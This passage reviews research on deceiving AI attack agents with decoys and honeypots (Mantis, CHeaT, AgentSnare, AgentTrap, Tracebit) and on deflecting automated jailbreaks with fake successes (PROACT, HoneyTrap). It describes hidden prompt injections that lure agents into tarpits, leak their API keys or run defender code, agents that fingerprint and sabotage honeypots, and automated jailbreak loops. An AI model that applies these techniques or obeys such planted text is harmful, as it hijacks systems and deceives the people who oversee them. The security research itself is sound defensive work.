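An attacker may ignore the decoys and go straight to the real system. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) tested an attack agent on a web service that leaked its real access key through a debugging page. The service also had decoys, including a backup file with a planted key. The agent read the real key and downloaded the protected records in six requests, without touching a decoy. Only two sessions included decoys, which is too few to tell how often this happens.

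Ghifiardi then put the bait where the agent had found the real key. A second test compared three versions of the service, using another small model that had been told which pages to visit.

| Debugging page | Records stolen | Agent cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks the real key | 20 of 20 sessions | 0 of 20 |
| Removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gives out a planted key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Removing the leak prevented all the thefts. The planted key only added detection, because the service cut off any client that used it.

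Defenders can remove only the flaws they know about. To protect against unknown flaws, a decoy has to draw attackers away from them even though the defender doesn't know where they are or how hard they are to exploit.

### Making the decoy the easiest target

*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes Mantis, a system that tries to draw attackers away from the real target with decoys that are very easy to attack. Mantis adds fake services to a machine, such as a file server that accepts anonymous logins. When an AI agent breaks into one, the reply contains a prompt injection, text that a language model may follow as if it were an instruction. Formatting codes hide this text from human readers.

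The hidden text tells the agent that it has almost succeeded and directs it to a tarpit, a service built to waste an attacker's time. Mantis's tarpit is a file system with endless folders whose names suggest passwords and backups. In a second mode, the hidden text leads the agent to run a command that gives the defender control of the attacker's machine.

The main tests used three agents, running on GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and three practice machines with simple flaws. Without Mantis, the agents broke in on 60% to 100% of attempts, depending on the agent and the machine. With Mantis, they broke in on less than 3%, and Mantis trapped the agent or took over the agent's own machine in about 95% of runs.

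The few failures show that a decoy's reliability depends heavily on how easy it is to exploit. Agents sometimes made mistakes when exploiting one decoy, a login page with a database flaw, and then moved on to the next most promising service, which could be the real one. The fake file server, which required only an anonymous login, was more reliable.

*Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) describes CHeaT, a tool that uses 15 techniques to plant misleading text more widely, in files, logs, web pages and service banners. For example, a note may claim that all known flaws have been fixed, or three files may each refer the reader to the next in an endless loop. In one experiment, an agent found a folder called "private_docs" that contained 250 nested folders, and it reached the innermost one in all 20 trials.

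The full test used PentestGPT, an attack agent, with GPT-4o on 11 practice machines. With ten pieces of planted text on each machine, the agent never got in, which Ayzenshteyn and colleagues report as a 100% success rate for the defence. However, the agent had gained initial access to only seven of the machines without the defence, so the results on the other four provide little evidence about CHeaT's effectiveness.

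### Why fixed decoys stopped working

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues expected their methods to keep working on later models because the methods exploit basic features of how language models work. The 2026 paper *AgentSnare* tested this with 13 fixed decoys based on CHeaT and Mantis. Four newer models attacked 15 web applications from CVE-Bench, the benchmark of real flaws described earlier.

The decoys did not change the number of successful attacks. Agents showed no reaction to eight of them, and each of the other five used up only one or two of an agent's actions.

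Six decoys failed because they were unrelated to what the agent was trying at the time. Another five failed because agents could easily check them. For example, one decoy was a claim that a certain user had a weak password, so the agent looked at the list of users, found no such name and moved on. In the last two cases, the agent already had an attack that worked and carried on with it.

The researchers adapted the decoys for web applications and put many of them in hidden page comments, so this was not an exact repeat of the earlier experiments. A planted file on a machine the agent is already exploring might work better.

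Fixed decoys did work in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, where they only had to trigger a router. An agent that opens a fake page identifies itself even if it does nothing more with the decoy. One or two actions on a decoy were too few to protect a live system in the AgentSnare test, but they could have been enough to trigger the router.

In the 51 valid ARTEX runs with the fixed plan, the router confirmed the attacker from a lure 23 times and from an attack pattern sent to a likely target 28 times. The lures were also tailored to each application. The system's success is therefore not evidence that generic bait would work with a router.

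### How AgentSnare builds a decoy during the attack

*AgentSnare*, first posted in July 2026, responds to these failures with a decoy that grows as the agent explores it:

1. A proxy in front of the live application adds hints to its replies, for instance in page comments and in the file that tells search engines which pages to avoid. The hints lead to a maintenance login that needs no password. The proxy doesn't change how the application handles requests, so its real flaws remain exploitable.
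2. An agent that follows the hints arrives in ShadowOS, a simulated operating system. ShadowOS keeps a ledger of everything it has shown the agent, such as files and passwords, and of every change the agent has made.
3. When the agent asks about something in the ledger, ordinary program code answers without using a language model.
4. When the agent looks somewhere new, a small language model writes a reply and lists the facts that would make it true. A map of connected clues limits what the model may invent. A settings file can reveal a database password, for example, but not an unrelated way to become administrator.
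5. The program checks that the reply fits the command, agrees with the ledger and leaks no real secrets. If it passes, the new facts go into the ledger and the agent sees the reply. If not, the agent gets an error message that adds no new facts.

The ledger helps prevent the contradictions seen in earlier language-model honeypots, and it also handles checks that take little effort. If a file mentions a user account, the agent will find that account when it looks.

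The researchers trained the small model, a version of Qwen3-4B, to keep attackers interested. A larger model played both the attacker and the writer of the decoys. For each move by the attacker, the writer proposed three replies, and the simulated attacker generated four possible next moves for each reply. The researchers chose the reply that most often led the attacker to continue exploring the decoy. They trained the small model on 24,807 of these choices, none of which came from the test applications.

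The trained model runs on one graphics card. Its median reply took about 0.16 seconds, even with 32 attackers at once, so it avoids the long delays that made agents suspicious in Vero and colleagues' tests.

### Three measures of an agent's attention

Counting break-ins shows whether a defence worked but not what the attacker was doing. *AgentSnare* therefore adds three measures:

- **Delay** is the share of all the agent's actions that go to the decoy.
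- **Divert** is the share of actions that go to the decoy after the agent has first entered it.
- **Defuse** is the share of the agent's claimed successes that rest on evidence from the decoy.

Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, enters the decoy on the 20th and sends 48 of the remaining 80 there. Delay is 49%, because the first entry counts along with the 48 later actions, and Divert is 60%. If the agent claims success four times and three of those claims use a password from the decoy, Defuse is 75%.

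The researchers compared AgentSnare with Cowrie and with HoneyLLMd, a honeypot whose replies come from GPT-5.4-mini. The same hints pointed to all three. The attackers ran on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, MiniMax M3 and GLM-5.3, which gave 60 pairs of attacker and application. Each attacker had three attempts at each application, and a pair counted as exploited if any attempt succeeded.

| Defence | Delay | Divert | Defuse | Pairs exploited |
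|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 29 of 60 |
| 13 fixed decoys | – | – | – | 29 of 60 |
| Cowrie | 15.6% | 19.9% | 28.9% | 19 of 60 |
| HoneyLLMd | 28.4% | 34.3% | 71.4% | 13 of 60 |
| AgentSnare | 49.9% | 57.2% | 89.5% | 0 of 60 |

Even Cowrie, whose replies are mostly scripted, did better than the fixed decoys. It gives the agent a system to explore, while most of the fixed decoys were single pieces of text with nothing further to explore.

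AgentSnare prevented every break-in, although its decoys drew only about half of the agents' actions and the rest went elsewhere, including to the live application. The false successes may have helped, but agents claimed success about four times per run on average, so a false success often did not end the attack. The experiment doesn't show why diverting about half of the actions was enough.

The finding of zero successes also rests on fewer than 60 useful cases, because the attackers failed on 31 of the 60 pairs even without a defence. Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.3 accounted for 24 of the 29 undefended successes. Chance also affects such small counts. For example, MiniMax M3 exploited three applications behind HoneyLLMd but only two with no defence. If the 29 pairs were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 12%.

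A further test used a fifth model, MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, to find out which parts of AgentSnare matter.

| Version of the decoy | Applications exploited |
|---|---|
| No decoy | 6 of 15 |
| GPT-6 Luna without ShadowOS | 4 of 15 |
| Untrained Qwen3-4B with ShadowOS | 3 of 15 |
| GPT-6 Luna with ShadowOS | 1 of 15 |
| Trained Qwen3-4B with ShadowOS | 0 of 15 |

GPT-6 Luna without the ledger did worse than the untrained Qwen3-4B with it, even though GPT-6 Luna is the stronger general model. The differences are only a few applications, so the order could change in a larger test. AgentSnare also withstood the decoy-aware agent that Cordeiro and colleagues built.

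### AgentTrap and a target that was easy to break

A similar idea had much less effect in *AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, October 2026). AgentTrap adds one fake endpoint to a web application. A language model writes the endpoint's replies, using the attacking agent's earlier requests and the state of the real application, and the replies show stronger signs of a flaw as the agent continues. Eventually the endpoint asks for an API key, a secret code that gives a program access to a paid service. The aim is to make the agent send the key it uses for its own language model.

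The test application had a real database flaw at another endpoint. Wang and colleagues ran eight attack agents three times with each of two language models, for a total of 48 runs per setup. The agents broke into the application in 46 runs (95.8%) with no defence, 38 (79.2%) with AgentTrap, 44 with a fixed fake reply, and 43 with a version that always asked for the key after three interactions.

Five of the eight prevented break-ins came from two agents running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an inexpensive model. In all six of their AgentTrap runs on that model, the agents handed over their API keys and failed to break in. Most of the others ignored the decoy or recognised the request for a key as a trap, then exploited the real flaw.

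Scoring differences don't explain why AgentSnare did so much better than AgentTrap. Under AgentSnare's rule, which counts a pair as exploited if any of three attempts succeeds, AgentTrap would have reduced the exploited pairs only from 16 to 14 out of 16.

The difficulty of the real target probably matters more, because a decoy has a better chance against an attacker who is stuck and looking for new leads. AgentTrap's agents almost always found and exploited the flaw when the target was undefended, so the decoy had little time to attract them. AgentSnare's agents failed on half of their pairs even with three attempts.

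The decoys also differed in size. AgentSnare placed hints throughout the application and led agents to a whole simulated machine, where each discovery could lead to another. AgentTrap offered one endpoint, partly to capture a key. The agents and models were different too, and nobody has tested both systems on the same targets, so the effect of each difference is unknown.

### Tracebit's tests in a cloud account

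Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (October 2026) covers Amazon's cloud rather than web applications. Tracebit is adding these techniques to its products, so the results are a vendor's account of its own technology.

Each agent started with a low-permission cloud account and had two hours to reach any of nine objectives, such as reading protected data or gaining more privileges. Every run included ordinary canaries. Tracebit then added nine kinds of trap, which it calls context bombs, separately and together. *Context bombs* (Cox, 2026) presented an earlier kind in July, which used short pieces of text meant to trigger the attacking model's own safety rules. The new ones include false documents, slow services and encrypted files that take a long time to crack.

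The tests covered 773 runs with seven models. At least one objective was reached in 70 of 71 runs with canaries alone, compared with 13 of 70 runs with all nine traps.

| Model | Runs reaching an objective with all traps |
|---|---|
| Astra, OpenAI's GPT-6-class model | 8 of 10 |
| Claude Opus | 3 of 10 |
| GLM | 2 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek | 0 of 40 |

The traps still slowed Astra down. Its average run took 81 minutes instead of 9, its model costs rose from $5.55 to $21.77, and it reached 1.1 objectives per run instead of 2.4. But an attacker can run several agents at once. If runs are independent, two Astra runs have a 96% chance of at least one success, and five Opus runs have an 83% chance. Tracebit itself reports that more capable models are harder to deceive.

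The delay helps most if somebody responds to the canaries' alarms. After five minutes, 41 of the 71 runs without the traps had reached an objective, compared with none of the 70 runs with them.

Some traps only delay attackers. With the encrypted files alone, GLM took an average of 31 minutes instead of four to reach its first objective, but it succeeded in all ten runs.

The most effective trap Tracebit describes was a false security report that labelled real targets as canaries. With this report alone, runs reaching an objective fell from 39 of 40 to 2 of 40 for the four models in the last row of the table. Some agents treated the warning as true and stopped early. Tracebit's summary gives no figure for the report alone against Astra, Opus or GLM, which did better against the full set of traps.

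Like the fake honeypots that Rowe, Custy and Duong proposed, the report makes real systems look like decoys. It uses the agents' caution against them and doesn't need a convincing decoy machine. The risk is that the report has to name the real targets, which gives a list of them to any attacker who doesn't believe it.

### Where deflection becomes counter-attack

A decoy that only wastes an attacker's time runs entirely on the defender's own machines. Some of the systems above go beyond diverting an attack and try to affect the attacker's machine. Mantis can take control of it, AgentTrap obtains a secret from it, and one CHeaT technique persuades an agent to download and run unknown code.

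The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access someone else's computer without authorization and obtain information from it. The law exempts authorized police and intelligence work, but not companies that strike back at an attacker. A defender probably could not avoid liability by arguing that the attacker's agent ran the command itself, because the machine's owner did not agree to let the defender in.

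Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that striking back raises legal and ethical concerns, which limit where anyone could use it. They ran their experiments only on isolated machines and on practice systems meant to be attacked. Using an API key captured by AgentTrap would mean entering somebody else's account, even though capturing the key may seem milder than taking over a computer.

A counter-attack could also damage an innocent person's system, because attackers often work from hijacked computers. And the agent may not be hostile. In one of Ghifiardi's tests, a legitimate AI agent already had the correct key but used the planted one it found on the debugging page. The service cut it off for 15 minutes, a mistake that is easy to reverse and much less serious than taking over its computer would have been.

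Attackers can also defend against such methods. In the AgentTrap tests, an agent called Strix ran its attack tools in a separate environment without access to its API key, so it could not have leaked the key even if the model had followed the instruction. An attacker who isolated the agent's machine in the same way would limit what Mantis could reach.

A defender who wants only to protect the live system has little reason to take the risks of a counter-attack. In the main Mantis tests, the tarpit kept attackers from their goal almost as reliably as the counter-attack. In the AgentSnare tests, AgentSnare prevented every break-in without touching the attackers' machines.

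## Whether attackers recognise decoys and what they do next

An attacker who recognises a decoy may avoid it, attack it anyway or sabotage it, so researchers need to measure recognition and behaviour separately. People and language models differ in both.

### Professional testers in the Tularosa study

In the Tularosa study, professional red teamers, whom organisations hire to find weaknesses by attacking their networks, spent a day attacking a simulated company network. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analyses the results of 123 of the 139 participants.

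Each participant worked alone on an identical copy of a network with 50 real machines. About half of the copies also contained 50 decoys. These answered scans much like real machines, but every exploit against them failed. The researchers told some participants in each half that there might be deception on the network. The table gives averages per participant. EternalBlue is a well-known exploit for Windows file sharing that worked on several of the real machines.

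| Group | Participants | Successful exploits reported | EternalBlue attempts detected on real machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 8.4 | 3.87 |
| No decoys, warning | 28 | 4.8 | 3.82 |
| Decoys, no warning | 30 | 2.3 | 2.90 |
| Decoys and warning | 30 | 1.9 | 0.87 |

Decoys reduced the number of successful exploits. Participants who faced them also targeted fewer real machines, an average of 23 instead of 32. No defenders took part in the exercise, so this protection came from deflection alone. The decoys would also have worked as alarms, because every participant who faced them triggered a decoy alert before reporting a successful exploit on a real machine.

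Only one participant correctly identified any decoys, and that person also mistook several real machines for decoys. Of the commands that contained a machine's address, 52% contained a decoy's, close to the 50% expected if participants had chosen at random among 50 real machines and 50 decoys.

If participants had chosen targets at random, the number of successful exploits would have halved, but in the groups without a warning the number fell by almost three quarters. Repeated failures may explain the additional drop. Participants who faced decoys without a warning produced 3,015 failure messages from EternalBlue, compared with about 1,100 in each of the other groups, though this difference was not statistically significant. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues suggest that these participants blamed themselves or their tools and kept retrying an exploit that could not work.

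### What a warning did to people

In the Tularosa study, Ferguson-Walter and colleagues found no statistically significant effect from warning participants about deception when there were no decoys. The drop from 8.4 to 4.8 successful exploits could be chance. Some participants who were warned but faced no decoys did blame their failures on deception that didn't exist, and one complained of spending most of the day on false trails. Later papers sometimes credit the warning alone with slowing participants. Cordeiro and colleagues, for instance, write that attackers "merely informed" about possible deception made less progress.

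The warning had clearer effects when there were decoys to find. Warned participants first touched a decoy after 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 minutes for unwarned participants, apparently because they went looking for the deception. The warned participants then made less progress. Only 11 of them tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 unwarned participants, and they made the fewest EternalBlue attempts on real machines.

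Ferguson-Walter and colleagues conclude that decoys may work better when attackers know about them. This is encouraging for defenders, who can't count on keeping decoys secret. However, the warning was vague and didn't help participants tell decoys from real machines. They also had only one day, while more than half said their usual assignments last a week or longer. With more time, they might have learned to recognise machines on which every exploit fails.

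### One questionnaire for people and language models

*Honeyquest* (Kahlhofer, Achleitner and colleagues, 2024) tested decoys without building a network, by showing 47 people short texts that an attacker might see while exploring a web application, such as a list of files or a web server's reply. Participants marked the lines they would attack, in order of priority, and any lines they suspected were traps. One list of files included a planted file, "keys.json", and one server reply contained a dangerously old version number and a planted address.

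Traps reduced participants' chance of finding a real weakness by about 22% on average. The questionnaire measures what catches an attacker's attention, but can't measure how long a trap would hold that attention.

*Hacking the Hackers* (Prinos, Brush and Denton, 2026), a white paper from Horizon3, reports the results of giving the same 174 texts to 21 language models. Each model made three decisions per text, for a total of 10,962. The table shows how often models and people marked the bait or the real weaknesses for attack.

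| What was marked | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Bait in lists of files | 82% | 42% |
| Bait in server configuration files | 87% | 54% |
| Bait in web server replies | 84% | 36% |
| Bait in web requests | 70% | 30% |
| All bait | 78.5% | 37% |
| Real weaknesses | 77.6% | 44% |

The models marked the bait about twice as often as people did, but they also found far more of the real weaknesses. They marked bait and real weaknesses at almost the same rate, so they may just have marked more of everything. Marking an extra line in a questionnaire has no downside, while following up every lead in a live attack takes time and money.

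### Attacking a suspected trap

Prinos and colleagues found almost no correlation across all 21 models between recognising traps and avoiding them. When a model's reasoning mentioned a trap, the model still attacked a trap 73% of the time and avoided it 20% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned traps in 98% of cases and Llama 4 Maverick in 10%, but they attacked traps at similar rates, 73% and 68%.

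The white paper's examples suggest some caution about the 73%. In one, the model Kimi K2.5 correctly identified two lines as traps and left them alone, then attacked a different planted line that it thought was real. If the figure includes such cases, it overstates how often models knowingly attack a decoy. The white paper also doesn't report how often models suspected traps in texts that contained none, so a model that mentions honeypots in nearly every answer could seem better at recognising them than it is.

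In another example, Claude Opus 4.7 found a web server that reported an extremely old version of Apache. It reasoned that the server might have many known flaws or might be a honeypot, and decided that it was worth probing either way. Probing can be a sensible choice when an attacker would lose little by hitting a decoy, so an implausibly old version number can still attract attackers who suspect one.

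### How recognition rose from 19% to 97%

Cordeiro and colleagues tested whether attack agents recognise decoys that are running services rather than texts. Their agent, Rouxii, used three open models of about 30 billion parameters each. It faced different combinations of a real SSH service and three open-source honeypots: Cowrie, Conpot (which imitates industrial controllers) and GasPot (which imitates fuel-tank gauges). The experiment produced 1,544 reports, including some from two other attack agents.

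Two versions of Rouxii ran the same probes and differed only in their prompts. The ordinary version received the raw results. The informed version also received a list of known signs of honeypots, an explanation of any signs in the results, and a rule for classifying the service.

Both versions received at least one telltale sign in more than 99% of cases, but the ordinary version usually failed to interpret it. It identified 19% of the honeypots, while the informed version identified 97%. The gap was widest for the industrial services, where recognition rose from 11% to 97%, probably because the models had less knowledge of these protocols. The ordinary version did recognise some signs without help, such as a machine accepting several nonsensical logins.

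The informed version had the signs and a rule in its prompt, so it was close to working through a checklist. Its success shows that public knowledge is enough to expose these three honeypots, but not that a language model can recognise an unfamiliar decoy. AgentSnare, the simulated machine described in the previous section, withstood the same decoy-aware agent, perhaps because the known signs belong to other programs.

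The low rate of false alarms also comes from tests on only one real service, an SSH service that the informed version mistook for a honeypot once in 142 cases. The experiment included no real industrial equipment, so it could not measure how often the agent would mistake a real controller for a decoy.

These results are compatible with those of Prinos and colleagues. Their questionnaire recorded which lines a model would attack, whereas the 97% is the share of correct labels, and an attacker can label something a trap and attack it anyway. The models in the questionnaire also had no list of signs, so they were closer to the ordinary version of Rouxii. A file called "passwords.txt" may have no technical sign of being a decoy, because careless employees create such files too.

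### Old honeypots and stale canaries

Rouxii relied on fingerprinting, telling a decoy from a real system by small differences in how it behaves. A honeypot such as Cowrie is a separate program that imitates a service, so it may handle unusual requests differently from the original. Anyone can study an open-source honeypot's code to find these differences. When researchers publish a difference, the developers can remove it, but the fix helps only operators who install it.

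Cordeiro and colleagues cite an internet-wide survey that identified 7,605 honeypots of nine kinds, 27% of which had not been updated in 31 months. They also cite an estimate that about one in five of the roughly 150,000 industrial control systems visible on the internet is a honeypot or otherwise abnormal. An attacker who knows this has good reason to check whether a controller is real before attacking it.

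Changing a honeypot's banner, the text it displays, isn't enough to hide it. When Xie and colleagues checked banners alone, they identified three of their eight honeypots and wrongly rejected one real machine. Their agent's usual check, which compares replies to unusual messages, identified four and rejected no real machines.

A decoy that poses as outdated software should display an old version, but the honeypot program behind it should be current. If that program is also out of date, attackers can recognise the honeypot by published signs and may exploit flaws in the program.

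Planted credentials can also become easier to recognise as they age. Tracebit's *deception vs autonomous ai attackers* warns that AI can search large amounts of data for canaries that don't match their surroundings or that nobody has used for six months. Defenders can reduce this risk by renewing canaries and copying the current naming style of real accounts. Tracebit gives no measurements, but the problem is plausible.

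### Sabotaging a recognised decoy

Attackers don't have to leave a honeypot after recognising it. Cordeiro and colleagues examined the code of the three honeypots and found ways to interfere with each:

- Conpot stopped answering, although its network ports still looked open and its log showed nothing unusual.
- GasPot kept running but showed false data, chosen by the attacker, to anyone who connected later.
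- Cowrie's session froze until it timed out. The attacker could also get past a filter that blocks connections to internal addresses, but another error prevented any connection from being made.

The researchers reported the problems before publication. Cowrie's developers have written fixes. GasPot's weakness comes partly from accurately imitating an old protocol with few protections.

A disabled honeypot no longer diverts or detects attackers, and a defender may assume from the lack of alerts that nobody is attacking. Checking that the ports are open would not have revealed the Conpot failure. A monitoring program should send an ordinary request at regular intervals and check the answer. False data is harder to notice, so defenders should compare a honeypot's settings with a trusted copy or restore it regularly.

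How often the models chose sabotage depended on how the researchers asked. When the researchers told the models that honeypots were present and asked for the next step, the models proposed exploiting 21% of the targets they had identified as honeypots. When offered a ready-made way to sabotage a honeypot, these models accepted in 99% of cases. The prompt described the work as an authorised security test, and Cordeiro and colleagues report that the same models refuse openly offensive requests made in isolation.

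The warning also made the agents more cautious. After learning that honeypots were present, the informed version avoided 40% of the targets it had planned to attack, while the ordinary version avoided 23%. Some of these targets were real services, so a warning can protect live systems as well as expose decoys.

### Catching attackers or steering them

Prinos and colleagues conclude that decoys will reliably catch an AI attacker but not steer it away from real targets. Traps in the questionnaire had no statistically significant effect on how often models marked real weaknesses, whereas they had reduced people's chances of marking them by 22%. In experiments with live decoys, however, the steering effects were large. The table compares the main tests.

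| Test | Setting | Information about decoys | Effect on real targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferguson-Walter and colleagues | People on a live network for a day | Warning for some participants | Fewer successful exploits |
| Kahlhofer and colleagues | People answering a questionnaire | Participants could mark traps | 22% lower chance of finding a weakness |
| Prinos and colleagues | Models answering a questionnaire | Models could mark traps | No significant effect |
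| Tracebit, ordinary canaries | Attack agents in a live cloud account | No warning described | 70 of 71 runs reached an objective |
| Tracebit, nine added traps | Attack agents in a live cloud account | One trap was a false report about canaries | 13 of 70 runs reached an objective |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the tests allow a decoy to do. In *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*, the blogger hrbrmstr (2026) points out that each model answered the questionnaire in a single step, without tools or memory. The model could mark both a trap and a real weakness in the same answer, so the trap could not waste its time, fill its memory with false leads or convince it that the attack had succeeded. These are the main ways live decoys steer an agent.

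The kind of decoy matters as well. Tracebit's ordinary canaries did almost nothing to stop its agents, which supports the view of Prinos and colleagues, but they are good alarms. Brucato (2026), in *Webinar*, describes an earlier Tracebit benchmark with ten models and 951 runs. In 95.9% of the runs that led to a compromise, a canary alerted the defender before the attack succeeded, with a median warning time of eight minutes. By the alarm-off test, these canaries are detection controls. Tracebit saw steering only when it added traps designed to change what the agents did next.

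AgentSnare also prevented every break-in in its main test, while fixed decoys had no effect. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than Prinos and colleagues make: simple bait catches AI attackers without steering them, while an elaborate decoy can sometimes do both. The AgentTrap tests showed that even elaborate decoys can fail when the real target is easy to break into.

An agent may also keep trying bait that no longer works. In one experiment by Ghifiardi, a service cut off three agents that had used a planted key, and some of them tried the key again minutes later. The service refused 58 further requests from the three agents. These requests kept the agents occupied but added no protection, because the service had already blocked them.

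### Warnings and refusals in live attacks

Cox reports that AI attackers in Tracebit's earlier benchmark were also significantly less likely to reach the worst outcomes when their prompt mentioned possible deception. According to hrbrmstr, the drop was large for Claude Opus 4.7. Prinos and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with their own results and needs further study.

One likely reason is that caution can hinder a live attack. An agent that distrusts every password may run extra checks, skip a working credential or give up. In the questionnaire, an agent can suspect a trap and still mark it for attack without consequences. Every model was also asked to look for traps in the questionnaire, so there was no unwarned group for measuring the effect of a warning.

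Cox doubted that defenders could use this effect, because the attacker writes the agent's prompt. Tracebit's later tests suggest that defenders can plant a warning in the environment instead. The false security report described in the previous section was such a warning, and it stopped four models in nearly every run. Unlike the vague warning in the Tularosa study, it named specific targets as canaries, which may explain its strong effect.

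Some agents respond to a decoy by refusing to continue. Tracebit designed the text of its July context bombs to cause such refusals and planted it in a decoy secret. Cox reports that over 152 runs with five models, the share of runs in which an agent gained full administrator rights fell from 57% without the text to 5% with it. Claude Opus 4.8 gained those rights in 93% of runs without the text and in none with it.

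A refusal protects the live system without an alarm, but it stops the attack instead of redirecting it. It also depends on the attacker's model refusing harmful requests, and an attacker can choose one that doesn't, like the modified Llama model in the tests on industrial controllers.

### Whether stronger models resist better

Horizon3 and Tracebit also disagree about whether more capable models are harder to deceive. Tracebit reports that they are, but Prinos and colleagues write that greater capability doesn't make models resistant, since all 21 models fell for decoys more often than people did.

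Models may be getting better at avoiding traps, judging by some of the figures from Prinos and colleagues. The share of traps taken fell from 92% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 77% for Opus 4.7 and 73% for Opus 4.8, and from 82% for GPT-5.4 to 72% for GPT-5.5. The pattern isn't universal, as Kimi K2.5 took 92% and the older Kimi K2 Thinking only 61%. All of these rates are well above the 37% for people.

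Prinos and colleagues count how often a model falls for a decoy, while Tracebit counts how often an agent reaches a real objective despite the decoys. A strong agent can fall for decoys and still reach its objective. Tracebit's nine traps slowed OpenAI's Astra but usually failed to stop it, while weaker agents in the same test often never recovered from the false leads.

Steering may therefore become less reliable as models improve, even if they still take bait. *Say Shibboleth* points out that developers increasingly train models and build harnesses to resist prompt injection, which is a further problem for decoys that depend on it. An alarm is less affected because it needs only one contact with the decoy, but it too will fail against an attacker who learns to avoid the bait altogether.

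## Misleading answers and weaker models in public AI services

A public AI service, such as a chatbot, has nowhere to put a decoy that only attackers would find. Attackers and customers use the same interface and send the same kind of text, and attackers want the answer itself. To deflect them, the company has to change either the answer or the model that writes it. It also has to decide whom to deflect, often from little more than the text of the request.

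Some attackers use prompts called jailbreaks to get a model to produce content that its developer forbids, such as working attack code. Others try to copy the model's abilities by collecting its answers and training their own model on them. Researchers call this model extraction, while AI companies usually call it distillation.

### Fake successes for automated jailbreaks

Programs now carry out many jailbreaks. One language model writes a prompt, the target model answers, and a judge (usually another language model) decides whether the answer is harmful. If the target refuses, the program uses the refusal to write a better prompt. Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, argue that plain refusals therefore help the attacker. Their system, PROACT, replaces them with fake successes so that the program stops searching:

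1. A language model checks whether the target has refused. If it hasn't, the user gets the normal answer.
2. After a refusal, a second model receives a short summary of the request and writes a reply that looks harmful but isn't. It may put meaningless text into Morse code, for example, so that the reply resembles secret instructions.
3. A third model judges the reply as an attacker's judge would. If the reply doesn't look harmful enough, the third model explains why and the second tries again, up to a set limit.

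In the notation of Zhao and colleagues, the defender wants a reply *r* for which

*S*ⱼ(*r*) × (1 − *S*g(*r*)) = 1

where *S*ⱼ is the attacker's verdict and *S*g is the truth, with 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The product is 1 only if the attacker sees a success and the reply is in fact harmless.

The loop in the third step tests only whether the reply looks harmful. To keep the reply harmless, PROACT relies on the second model's instructions and on showing that model a summary instead of the full request. This is a weak point because making a reply more harmful is one way to make it look more harmful.

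Zhao and colleagues tested PROACT on six models with four attack programs. The table shows their results for GPT-4.1-mini, averaged over the two strongest programs and four sets of harmful requests.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 89% |
| Filter on requests | 61% |
| PROACT | 33% |
| Filter on answers | 30% |
| Filter on requests, with PROACT | 25% |
| Filter on answers, with PROACT | 19% |

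An ordinary filter that checks the model's answers worked about as well as the fake successes. Combining them worked better than either alone, especially against X-Teaming, a program that spreads its attack over a whole conversation. With both defences, X-Teaming succeeded on at most 2% of the requests in any set.

The test favoured PROACT in one respect. GPT-4.1-mini was the standard model for both the attackers and the evaluators, so a reply that satisfied the defender's judge was likely to satisfy the attacker's too. Even so, X-Teaming succeeded on 74% to 80% of one set of requests against three smaller open models. A human attacker could also decode the Morse code and find nothing in it.

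PROACT acts only after a model refuses a request, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that it doesn't affect ordinary users. But models sometimes refuse harmless requests by mistake, and PROACT would give the people who made them fake answers. The researchers measured usefulness with a benchmark of ordinary instructions, which models would seldom refuse.

### HoneyTrap and gradual attacks

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HoneyTrap*, deal with attackers who begin with innocent questions and work towards a forbidden request. Four language-model agents share the defence:

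- The Threat Interceptor adds a short delay and gives a vague answer.
- The Misdirection Controller writes technical-sounding answers which suggest that the attacker is close to success but contain nothing useful.
- The Forensic Tracker records the conversation and works out the attacker's strategy.
- The System Harmonizer checks the other agents' answers and adjusts how strongly the system misleads.

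For the main test, Li and colleagues built a set of 100 hostile and 100 harmless conversations, each three to ten turns long. The hostile ones used seven strategies, such as role play, flawed arguments and gradual changes of topic. Language models scored every answer from 1 (harmless) to 5 (highly harmful). An attack succeeded if any answer in the conversation scored 4 or more, and an answer that scored exactly 2 counted as misleading.

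| Model | Attacks that succeeded, best of four other defences | Attacks that succeeded, HoneyTrap | Conversations with a misleading answer, HoneyTrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.4% | 6.4% | 53% |
| GPT-4 | 11.8% | 5.7% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.2% | 14.0% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 26.4% | 9.4% | 67% |

HoneyTrap let fewer attacks through on all four models, though the models are old. It also remained effective against attacks packed into a single prompt, which succeeded 2% to 17% of the time.

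The last column is weaker evidence because it records a judge's rating of the text and doesn't test whether an attacker would believe the answer. Defences that don't try to mislead anyone also produced answers rated "misleading" in up to 32% of conversations.

The measure of the attacker's resource use has a similar problem. It adds up the tokens (word fragments) in a conversation with a fixed number of turns, so long-winded answers raise it even if a real attacker would have left. The results are also hard to reconcile, because Li and colleagues report that HoneyTrap's lead over the other defences on GPT-3.5 Turbo was 39% to 62%, but also that attackers used 19.8 times as many resources.

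HoneyTrap slows the service down. An interaction takes 1.2 to 1.5 seconds, and the system handles 1.8 requests a second, compared with 2.3 for GPT-4 alone. Li and colleagues treat the delay as part of the defence.

They also conclude that HoneyTrap doesn't make answers to harmless users worse. The four models had average helpfulness scores between 7.1 and 8.4 on the harmless conversations, but the results don't include scores for the same models without HoneyTrap. These conversations were also easy to recognise as harmless, since they covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and writing.

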